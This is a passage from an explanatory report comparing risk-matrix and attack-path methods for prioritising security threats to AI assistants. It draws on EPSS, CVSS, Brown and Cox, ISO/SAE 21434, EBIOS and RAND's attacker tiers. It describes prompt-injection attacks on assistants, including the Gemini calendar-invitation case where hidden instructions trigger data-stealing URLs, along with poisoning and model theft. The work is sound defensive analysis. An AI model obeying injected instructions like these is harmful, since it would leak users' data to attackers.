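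The approval rule for outbound email creates a similar problem for the company assistant, because it can be entered in more than one place in the score. An assessor who treats approval as removing the agent's autonomy gets 8.1, one who leaves autonomy unchanged and counts approval as a strong defence gets 5.6, and one who does both gets 5.4. In the assistant's attack tree, the rule could be entered in only one place, and it reduced the chance of a leak by 90%.

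### Do attack trees reduce disagreement?

An attack tree can turn a vague disagreement into a question the team can answer. White-box attack 5 manipulates the internal numerical form of a prompt in an open model. GPT-4o rated it as needing local access and high privileges, while the other two models rated it as needing neither. The ratings may be based on different situations. In a tree, the first step would be "the attacker obtains the model's files". That step is trivial if anyone can download the model, but hard if the company keeps it on a protected server.

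Assessors who break an attack into the same steps can still score it differently. Suppose two assessors agree that an attack has three steps, but one gives each step a 40% chance of success and the other gives each 60%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole path a 6.4% chance of success for the first assessor and 21.6% for the second, so a modest disagreement about each step becomes a more than threefold disagreement about the path. If the assessors score the path by its hardest step instead, their estimates stay at 40% and 60%, but they may disagree about which step is hardest.

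Assessors may also disagree about the tree's structure, such as whether an attacker needs both of two preconditions or only one. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree, that choice determines whether model tampering scores 6.5 or 7.5. Two assessors who agreed on every probability in the company assistant's tree would still reach different totals if only one of them had thought of the stolen password.

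## Does ease of exploitation show which attacks will happen?

Ease of exploitation is a weak guide to which attacks will happen. Attackers ignore most published software flaws, including many that are easy to exploit, and a determined attacker may take a hard route. A likelihood-impact matrix also needs the chance that someone tries an attack. Most attack-path scores leave that chance out, and some researchers doubt that anyone can estimate it reliably.

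### An attacker's choice is not a fixed probability

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticised a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism:

risk = (chance of an attack) × (chance of success, given an attempt) × (harm)

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for accidents such as reactor failures, but an attacker, unlike a reactor, might respond to the risk assessment. Suppose a defender ranks five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the order. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and chooses the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned it. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the defender ranked first, so even a random ranking would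 correctly predict the attack.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants the one more likely to succeed. That seems to be B, so the defender should protect heavily against it.

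But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and otherwise the attacker switches to A. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths for this case and two others:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths with heavy protection against B | Expected deaths with light protection against both |
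|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work and gives up if neither would. The defender's estimates of success are the same in every row, yet the chance of attack A ranges from 0% to 40%. Brown and Cox advise a defender who cannot tell which row applies to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that option is light protection against both attacks, with at most 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000.

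Attackers of AI systems can often do this kind of research with little effort. Someone who wants to attack the company assistant could test instructions on another copy of the same model, if one is available, and send only those that worked.

### The damage to path scores

The argument weakens likelihood ratings most, because they include the attacker's choice. It also affects any path score that a team reads as a probability, because an attempt's chance of success depends on who makes it and when. Brown and Cox point out that patient attackers, who wait for favourable conditions, will succeed more often than hasty ones.

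Past success rates can even put two attacks in the wrong order, as in these invented figures from Brown and Cox:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for each kind of attacker, but A appears about four times as likely to work overall because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthened its protection against A and everyone switched to B, both groups of attackers would succeed more often than before.

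A security team can avoid this error by having the same testers try both attacks, or by recording results separately for each skill level. The structure of an attack path also changes less than its score, because the customer records have to leave through some exit no matter who attacks the assistant or how they get in.

### The reply to Brown and Cox

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, defended the formula, arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. They also disputed a claim that experts predict adversaries' actions slightly worse than random guessing.

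Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. As evidence of the experts' poor record, they cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts. Ezell had mentioned a US military forecasting system that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation in which a naive model nearly reached that target, largely by projecting the past forward, although such a model would miss every new outbreak of conflict.

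Brown and Cox are right that the formula can mislead, but their examples are invented, so they don't show how often it does. They accept that a defender can model what the attacker might learn, which in the example would mean estimating the probability of each row in the table. The disagreement is therefore about whether a team has any evidence for such estimates. Brown and Cox would rather put the effort into making systems resilient to whatever attack comes, but Rozell notes that this is difficult in much the same ways as ranking risks.

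### Which software flaws attackers use

Ordinary software has a large record of attacks to check against. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) examined 192,035 published vulnerabilities and found exploitation activity for 12,243 of them, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. The evidence, which came from intrusion detectors and decoy servers around the world, includes failed attempts but misses attacks that the detectors did not recognise.

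The paper presents the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public score. EPSS estimates the probability that detectors somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates it from 1,477 variables, including the CVSS factors, the vulnerability's age and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. Jacobs and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to fix, using the attacks recorded in December 2022:

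| What the team fixes | Share of all vulnerabilities | Share of attacked vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| Those an attacker can exploit without an account | 70% | 88.1% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| Highest EPSS scores | About 15% | 90.4% |

Knowing that an attack needs no account helps only a little, because a random 70% of vulnerabilities would cover about 70% of the attacked ones. Only 5.1% of the vulnerabilities that need no account had any recorded attack that month. The highest CVSS scores do about twice as well as chance, and EPSS about six times as well. Published exploit code was the most influential group of variables in EPSS, so whether someone has already written an attack is evidently more informative than whether the attack looks easy.

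Later versions have kept this advantage. Jacobs (2025) reported in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would cover 74.6% of the attacked ones, but would require fixing 50.7% of all vulnerabilities. EPSS achieved similar coverage with 6%. The latest version, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security builds EPSS, so these results come from its developers.

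An outside test produced a less impressive result. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, supposed that a team could examine only 5% of new vulnerabilities, and ranked each one by its scores 30 days after publication. They excluded those already in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, then counted how many of the selected ones entered it during the next 180 days:

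| Vulnerabilities published | Number ranked | Later added to the catalogue | Found by EPSS version 4 | Found by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 (3 to 9) |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 (1 to 5) |

The ranges in the last column show how much the results depend on how the team broke ties. In the 2025 group, CVSS filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places from vulnerabilities that all scored 9.8. EPSS would have done better than CVSS that year however the team broke the ties, but the 2026 numbers are too small to show which score is better. Both scores missed 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the 2025 group and six of the 11 in the 2026 group.

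EPSS probably did worse here partly because the test excluded vulnerabilities already known to be under attack. It is easier to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw than that they will start. The test also counted only entries in a fairly small catalogue, not every attempt a detector recorded.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of EPSS. Fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in the government's catalogue had ever scored above 0.5 before they were added, and 22.4% had no score by then. A threshold of 0.5 is too strict for judging a ranking, because a score of 0.088 put a vulnerability in the top 7.3% in the test by Jacobs and colleagues. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because EPSS gives no warning of a flaw that attackers find before the public does.

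EPSS also tests Brown and Cox's argument, since attackers can read the scores and switch to low-scoring vulnerabilities. Jacobs and colleagues considered this possibility in 2023 but knew of no evidence that it had happened. They also found that the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Attackers in general are therefore somewhat predictable when a model can learn from millions of recorded attempts and update its forecasts daily. This is much weaker evidence about how one determined attacker will choose between several ways into one company.

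Even a correct EPSS score gives only the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world, whereas a matrix needs the chance that someone attacks a particular company and succeeds.

### Do easy systems fall faster?

Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, tested scores for whole systems instead of single vulnerabilities. They used records from an international cyber-defence exercise with more than 100 participants, in which 34 attacks succeeded. For each attack, they compared the time the attackers needed with 18 measures calculated from the CVSS scores of the system's vulnerabilities.

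Holm and colleagues found that CVSS data alone did not accurately reflect how long the attacks took. Measures that used more of the data did better than those that considered only the most severe vulnerability. Although the study did not test attack trees, this result is a reason for caution about scoring a goal by its easiest path, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do. Holm and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, in an exercise where attacking was the participants' job, so their results concern how quickly attackers compromise a system, not whether anyone would choose to attack it.

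Schulze and Erdle, in *What Motivates Cyberattacks*, made a cruder, worldwide comparison between the number of published vulnerabilities and the number of cyberattacks from 2000 to 2024. They found a modest correlation, strongest when attacks lagged vulnerabilities by a year. They suggest that attackers typically take about a year to exploit new flaws, but two totals that both grow over time would correlate even if neither affected the other.

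### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, show how much attempted and successful attacks can differ. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a remote attacker run code on a web server. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after their release.

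Most of that activity apparently failed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Four days later, Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) described a confirmed success against a decoy server that a security researcher had set up to attract attacks. The attacker made the server leak part of its memory, then used addresses from the leak to run code. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no successful large-scale attacks.

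EPSS would count these flaws as exploited from the first recorded attempt. A team that copied an EPSS score into its matrix would have greatly overestimated the likelihood of a successful attack, at least for those first days. Experts can also misjudge how exploitable a new flaw is, as the early fears show.

Precautions, as well as the difficulty of the attack, may explain why so few attempts succeeded. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide, and Constantin reports that Japanese banks went offline. If these precautions stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked, the forecast of mass exploitation helped prevent what it predicted, a benign version of Brown and Cox's self-defeating ranking. A team therefore cannot judge the original forecast just by counting the break-ins that followed, some of which may not have come to light yet.

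### AI attacks without a record

EPSS scores only vulnerabilities in CVE, the public list of known software flaws. For the company assistant, it could help estimate the chance that someone breaks into a server through an unpatched program, which might lead to poisoning or theft of the model's files. It has no score for an email with hidden instructions, a doctored training example or an attempt to copy the model through queries, unless the attack exploits a listed flaw in a particular product. The detectors behind EPSS mostly look for known patterns in network traffic, so they would be unlikely to detect a persuasive sentence in an email. Catalogues of attacks on language models, such as the one that Gandhi and colleagues started, record what has worked in tests but not how often attackers try it on real companies.

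Incident databases fill only part of this gap. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It found that 81 (61%) were misuse, 36 (27%) were unreliable outputs and seven (5%) involved suppliers. "Misuse" includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection, so the 61% does not measure the share that were attacks on AI systems. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and for models that gradually lose accuracy to reporting bias, because companies often keep such failures private. Poisoning and model theft are probably underreported too, since the victim may never detect them.

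The percentages also need caution because the paper describes the incidents inconsistently. Its results section dates them to between May and November 2025 and puts misuse first, while its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and unreliable outputs and bias as the most common.

An incident database can show that an attack has happened outside a laboratory, how the attacker did it and what harm followed. This is enough to reject a rating of "purely theoretical" or to add a missing branch to an attack tree. The database cannot show how likely an attack is, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed. Suppose it contains ten thefts of customer data through company assistants in a year. If 1,000 companies use such assistants, the reported rate is 1% a year, and if 100,000 do, it is 0.01%. Unreported thefts would raise either figure by an unknown amount.

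### When attackers have AI tools

Ratings for skill and effort depend on the kind of attacker assumed, so they go out of date when AI tools let people do more. This can change the order of attack paths. In the earlier cost example for the assistant, the injected email cost $4,000 and the stolen password $1,500. If an AI tool cut the cost of developing the injected instructions from $3,000 to $300, the injected email would cost $1,300 and become the cheapest path.

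The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology is just as sensitive. If automated tools appear for an attack that was previously difficult to discover and carry out, two of the eight likelihood ratings rise from 3 to 9. This adds 1.5 to the average, enough to move a threat from 4.5 (medium) to 6 (high).

The need for specialist knowledge may also protect systems less than it did. An outsider can now use a language model to learn much of the hospital work that an attack on the healthcare assistant's orchestrator requires. The model cannot supply things like one hospital's unpublished procedures or a working login, so a team should check which kind of knowledge a rating depends on.

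Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks, and AI tools may not speed up both equally. According to The Next Web, security researchers reported flaws in PHP after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Those flaws turned out to be hard to exploit.

Empirical Security presents EPSS as a way to cope with a coming surge of vulnerabilities that AI will accelerate. EPSS can respond to new attacks within days, but it learns from how attackers behaved in the past. Published exploit code has been a good predictor, presumably in part because it took effort to write, so few vulnerabilities had any. If AI makes exploit code easy to write for almost every flaw, its existence will no longer show which flaws attackers care about. Hand-made ratings aren't updated daily as EPSS is, so a team should at least date each rating and record what tools it assumed the attacker had.

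### Naming the attacker

A team can define several tiers of attacker and ask which attack paths each could complete, instead of estimating the chance of each attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, does this for theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five tiers of attack. The lowest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. The report also describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand the corresponding tier.

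The company could use a smaller version for its customer records, with illustrative judgements like these:

| Path | Opportunist with a few days and $1,000 | Criminal group with several months and $1 million | Employee with an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Stolen password | Possible | Likely | Not needed |
| Planted document | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

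The company can put off defending against the planted document if it wants to withstand only opportunists, but not if it also worries about its own staff, because an employee can already add files to the shared documents. Better password protection would not stop an employee either, since an employee has no need to steal a password.

This approach avoids the error in Brown and Cox's table of success rates because it doesn't average elite attackers with ordinary ones. The team also doesn't have to guess which of several feasible paths an attacker will choose. The company still has to decide which tiers to plan for, but judging whether a criminal group would want its customer records is easier than assigning a probability to every attack. The method may leave several paths tied within a tier, as it does for the criminal group.

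Attacker tiers also go out of date. RAND defined them largely by people, time and money, and AI tools can now do some of those people's work. An amateur with $1,000 in late 2026 may be able to complete attack paths that required a professional in 2024, so the company would need to test each tier with the tools available to attackers in that tier.

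## How do security teams choose between the methods or combine them?

Security teams choose a method mainly based on the decision they have to make. They can use a risk matrix to review many threats quickly, and attack-path analysis to choose between designs or controls. Established standards combine the two, using attack paths to judge how feasible an attack is and a matrix to weigh that feasibility against the attack's impact.

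| Decision | Suitable method | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of many threats deserve a closer look? | A systematic list, then a coarse matrix | What the system does, what data it holds, who trains and runs the model |
| Which design is safer? | An attack tree for each design | Data flows, tools, permissions, approval points |
| What should the team fix now in a live system? | An attack graph, or a decision tree such as SSVC | Current configuration, known flaws, signs of exploitation |
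| Which controls should the company buy? | A comparison of sets of controls | Chances of attempts and success, losses, costs |
| What should a board or regulator see? | A small matrix backed by attack paths | Defined levels, limits on acceptable risk, evidence for each rating |

### Screening many threats

A team that ranks threats too early can miss the worst ones. Shostack + Friends objects to the common demand to focus on high-priority threats, because a team that has not searched systematically tends to choose whatever comes to mind first. The team may also stop searching once it has found a few serious threats, or seems to have found enough to use up its budget, and never return to the threats it ignored. The post recommends finding out what can go wrong before deciding what to do about it, and ranking threats only as part of that decision.

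This takes longer, but the search need not be open-ended. OWASP provides a decision tree that goes through a catalogue of AI threats and drops those that cannot apply. Here are some of its questions, with answers for the company assistant, supposing that the company fine-tunes a model from a supplier:

| Question | Answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Does untrusted text enter the prompt? | Yes, from email and shared documents | Indirect prompt injection |
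| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The supplier, then the company | A tampered model from the supplier; poisoned fine-tuning data |
| Who runs the model? | The company | Tampering with the model in use |
| Is the fine-tuned model valuable? | Yes | Model theft |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of prompts and retrieved documents |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Malicious code or links in its answers |

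OWASP adds resource exhaustion for every system. Using the questions, the team finds several threats missing from its original list of four. One is an image link with stolen data in its address, like the one in the OpenClaw study. The team can then rate all the threats on a coarse matrix, with a cut-off low enough to allow for rating errors.

### Comparing designs

Attack trees are most useful before the team builds a system, when moving an approval step or removing a tool is easy. The team needs a diagram of the data flows and a list of what each part of the system may read or do. It usually doesn't need to know how often attacks will happen, because if two designs would attract the same attackers and expose the same data, the one where an attack is less likely to succeed is safer, however many attackers there are.

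Sometimes no version of a feature is safe enough. Microsoft advises teams to decide early what the system must never do, and to rethink any feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people it affects. For the assistant, the company might require an employee to approve every email containing customer records before it is sent, a rule that a ranked list of threats would not produce.

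### Fixing a live system

Once a system is running, the team can use software to generate an attack graph from the system's actual configuration. The graph shows whether a flaw lies on a route to something valuable, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers anywhere are to try to exploit it. A heavily attacked flaw on an isolated test machine may matter less than a rarely attacked one on the server that stores the assistant's model.

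SSVC goes straight to an action instead of a score. Its version for organisations that install patches asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four actions:

- Defer: do nothing for now.
- Scheduled: fix the flaw during normal maintenance.
- Out-of-cycle: fix it sooner, with overtime if necessary.
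- Immediate: put every available person on it and interrupt normal work if necessary.

Suppose a scan finds a flaw in the software on the model server. If only internal machines can reach the server and nobody is exploiting the flaw, the company might schedule the fix. The fix would become much more urgent if attackers began exploiting the flaw and the server were open to the internet. The company agrees on these rules in advance, so two people who disagree about the urgency can find which of these facts they disagree about.

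SSVC suits flaws that somebody can patch. It is less helpful for prompt injection, where the team can't tell from a rating of "immediate" whether to add a filter, remove a tool or require approval. It can also rate many jobs as equally urgent, as it did with the 56 published attacks.

### The vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, combines attack paths with a matrix. Its first edition is dated August 2021 (ISO, 2021). In December 2025, Krzeszewski reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that a second edition was in development.

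Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe six activities:

1. The team identifies what needs protecting and what damage could follow. If someone tampered with braking messages, for example, a car might brake hard at high speed and cause a collision.
2. It identifies threats that could cause the damage, such as forged messages to the brake controller.
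3. It rates the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy.
4. It traces attack paths, either down from the attacker's goal with an attack tree or up from known weaknesses.
5. It rates the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, with a matrix or a formula. If several paths lead to the same threat, the most feasible one counts.

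The standard leaves much of the detail to the team, including the matrix itself. For feasibility, a team can use the CVSS exploitability formula, consider how close the attacker must get, or add up points for the effort an attack requires. EVITA, a vehicle-security project that Abouelnaga and Jakobs compare with the standard, shows how such points can work. The last two columns give illustrative ratings for the company assistant:

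| What the attacker needs | Points | Injected email | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 up to a day; 1 a week; 4 a month; 10 six months; 19 longer | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 none; 3 proficient; 6 expert; 8 several kinds of expert | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 public; 3 restricted; 7 sensitive; 11 known to very few | 0 | 7 |
| Access | 0 unlimited; 1 up to a day; 4 up to a month; 10 longer | 0 | 4 |
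| Equipment | 0 standard; 4 specialised; 7 custom-made; 9 several custom-made items | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 21 |

EVITA rates an attack that totals 0 to 9 points at feasibility 5, the easiest level, and one that totals 20 to 24 points at feasibility 2. The uneven points limit how far easy factors can offset a hard one. An attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time alone, which already puts it in the middle level.

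EVITA also keeps a separate risk level for each kind of harm. One attack that posts false speed limits gets level 5 for safety, 4 for financial harm and 6 for operation. Separate levels prevent an average from hiding a safety problem, but someone must still decide which kind of harm matters most.

Like most attack-path scores, the standard's feasibility rating does not account for whether anyone will attempt the attack. This omission is easier to justify for cars, which many people can access for years, than for one company's AI assistant.

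### The French method, EBIOS Risk Manager

EBIOS Risk Manager pays more attention to who might attack. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), the English guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, divides the work into five workshops:

1. Scope: the organisation selects its most important processes and information, usually five to ten items. It lists the events it fears, rates their severity, and checks its basic security. It deals with accidents here too, through ordinary security rules.
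2. Attackers: it pairs possible attackers with what they might want, and keeps the most relevant pairs.
3. Strategic scenarios: it traces the broad routes each attacker could take, including routes through suppliers and partners. Each scenario gets a severity rating.
4. Operational scenarios: it draws the technical steps of each route as an attack graph and rates the likelihood from 1 to 4, often by the route that takes the attacker least effort.
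5. Treatment: it places the scenarios on a grid of severity and likelihood, decides which risks to accept, and plans measures against the others.

In the guide's example, a competitor wants to steal research from a vaccine manufacturer. Breaking in directly is "very likely" to work, going through a partner laboratory is "likely", and going through the company's IT supplier is "nearly certain", because the supplier has extensive access and weak security. A matrix with a single row for stolen research would not have shown that the supplier was the most likely route. The supplier resists security measures, so the risk stays high even after treatment, and the managers consider buying a stake in the supplier or replacing it.

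In the last EBIOS workshop, the team also checks whether the scenarios cover every severe event identified in the first workshop. It then prioritizes securing the steps an attacker is most likely to complete and the points attackers would pass through, including steps shared by several attack paths, such as the assistant's outbound email.

The likelihood scale still leaves out the chance that someone will attempt the attack, but the method does include the attacker's motivation and resources, which a CVSS score does not. One weakness is that the method assigns the same severity to every route in a strategic scenario, even if some routes would do more harm.

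For the accreditation of an information system, the usual timetable in ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* guide is to review the whole study every three years and the technical scenarios every year. That is too slow for an assistant whose model changes every quarter, but organisations can set shorter periods. Version 1.5 of the guide (2024) keeps the five workshops. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) gives an overview of risks to whole AI systems, not just their components. It does not list every vulnerability, so teams can use it to find scenarios but not to check that they have found them all.

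### A test on Google's Gemini assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to assess the risk to people who use Google's Gemini assistants. They demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. In several, the attacker hides instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini reads when the user asks about upcoming meetings. When the user later says "thanks", the assistant starts a video call or opens a web address that contains stolen data.

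Each attack's impact is its highest rating for money, operation, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the user must do. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and 0.6 to just under 1.2 as "unlikely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. The researchers rated the attacks once as they stood and once on the assumption that Google had adopted a set of defences they proposed:

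| Attack | Impact | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows at home, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive content, switching on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very low |
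| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |

Before the defences were applied, ten of the 14 attacks (71%) were rated high risk or worse, though the abstract gives 73%. The demonstrations are good evidence that these attacks needed no special equipment and that high was a sensible rating for them in early 2025.

The ratings for the defended system are much weaker evidence, because nobody attacked that system to obtain them. Nassi and colleagues judged that an attacker would now need a GPU cluster, doctoral-level AI skills, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The six ratings are therefore 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2. One more point on any of them would raise the average to 1.33 and change all six medium risks to high.

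The narrow margin comes partly from averaging. On EVITA's scale, the same requirements would total at least 27 points, well within the hardest level. More seriously, attackers might not need all these things. If someone published a working attack, later attackers would need far less skill and time. The researchers also gave every kind of attack the same likelihood after treatment, although their plan uses five defences against some kinds and only one against others.

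Google told the researchers that it had deployed several defences and tested them extensively in-house. These included asking users for confirmation more often, handling web addresses more strictly and detecting injected text better. The ratings in the "after" column are for the researchers' own proposals, not Google's defences.

### Spending a limited budget

Buying controls from the top of a ranked list until the budget runs out can waste money. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that this approach does not reduce risk as much as possible when the uncertain benefits of different controls are correlated. Priority scores miss these correlations because they rate each item separately.

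The company assistant shows a simple case of overlap. Take the earlier expected losses of $142,000 from a leak and $12,000 from flooding, and suppose that limiting requests would reduce the loss from flooding to $2,000. All the controls below cost the same, and the company can afford two:

| Control | Annual saving on its own | Extra saving once the approval rule is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval of outbound email | $128,000 | |
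| Block every injected email | $79,000 | $7,900 |
| Train the model to obey injected text half as often | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| Prevent all password theft | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Limit requests | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A company that buys the two top-ranked defenses gets approval and email blocking. Approval and request limits would save about $2,000 more, even though request limits rank last, but that difference is well within the error of such estimates. More importantly, email blocking adds less than $8,000 to the savings from approval, although it appeared to be worth $79,000.

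Recalculating after each purchase solves this problem but can still miss the best combination of controls. If the attacker can also send data out through the open folder from the earlier example, the expected loss from a leak is about $213,000. Blocking injected email is the best single control, and preventing password theft is the best addition. Together they leave an expected loss of $22,500. Requiring approval for outbound email and closing the folder would leave only $14,200. Each of these controls saves less by itself than blocking injected email, because the attacker can use the other exit, so the company has to compare pairs of controls to find the best pair.

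Uncertainty is another reason to compare sets of controls. Two filters that rely on the same detection model may both miss the same attack, so combining one filter with an approval rule may be safer, even if each filter scores better alone than the rule does. Cox recommends choosing a set with the methods investors use to choose a portfolio. A small team can check the combinations directly, since ten controls make only 45 pairs. Comparing sets requires numerical estimates of savings and costs, so ordinal cost levels like those in the healthcare study are not enough.

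### Reporting to a board or regulator

A board has to decide which risks to accept, and a matrix helps if each risk level calls for a clear response. ANSSI suggests three levels. A low risk needs no action, a moderate one needs monitoring and gradual improvement, and a high one needs action soon, or the organisation should give up all or part of the activity. OWASP recommends a risk register that also records who is responsible for each risk and what they plan to do.

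Official definitions of risk fit a matrix better than a pure path score. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has a very similar definition. A report that gives only exploitability meets neither definition, though neither requires a team to multiply ratings or draw a grid.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout each system's life and, where appropriate, to protect the system against attacks such as poisoning and evasion. An assistant that answers questions about email would probably not count as high-risk, but one that scores job applicants could. OWASP has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard meant to support the Act.

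In the United States, Kressel and colleagues noted in April 2025 that NIST had not revised its catalogue of security controls for AI, so their SAFE-AI framework matches AI threats to existing controls for four parts of a system: its surroundings, software platform, model and data. They also advise organisations to reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile is organised by the security outcomes an organisation should achieve and is not a method for scoring threats.

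A report should also explain where its ratings come from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one AI developer that promises to map the "most likely and consequential" threats, including the attack pathways, but does not explain how it judges likelihood and severity or publish the scores. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a threat is missing because the developer rated it low or because nobody considered it.

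### What practitioners do

No published survey appears to show how many AI security teams use a matrix, attack paths or both. The closest evidence is a study of developers, *The Perils of Agency* (2026). Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents, each from a different product team, and asked them to rank five risks relevant to their own product.

The developers mostly ranked threats by their consequences for the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether it would break regulations. The closest factor to a likelihood rating was confidence in the system's robustness, which 14 mentioned. None of the main reasons in the paper was about how often attackers would try.

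Some developers gave a risk higher priority when nobody knew how to fix it, and lower priority when the fix looked easy. OWASP advises almost the reverse, starting with the highest risks and choosing cheap, quick controls. Both can be reasonable, since a team may need to start on a hard problem early even if it installs the easy controls first.

Engineering work and team responsibilities also affected what the developers did. Twenty-two mentioned the work that controls require, and 15 said that some risks belonged to other teams. One developer's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that was "not a priority for them". This is a particular problem for shared steps, because the team that must implement a control may not be the one that benefits.

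The study covers one company, and the researchers supplied the ranking exercise, so it is better evidence of the developers' reasons than of their usual procedures. Security specialists might also rank threats differently. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises older interviews suggesting that skills were scarce. Most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders interviewed at 28 organisations could not secure AI systems effectively, and a separate study of 72 practitioners found low awareness of security threats.

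Even AI red teams, specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf, may skip the analysis. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that they often focus on the model and neglect realistic attackers. Conventional red teams choose what to test by first considering particular attackers' goals, resources and techniques.

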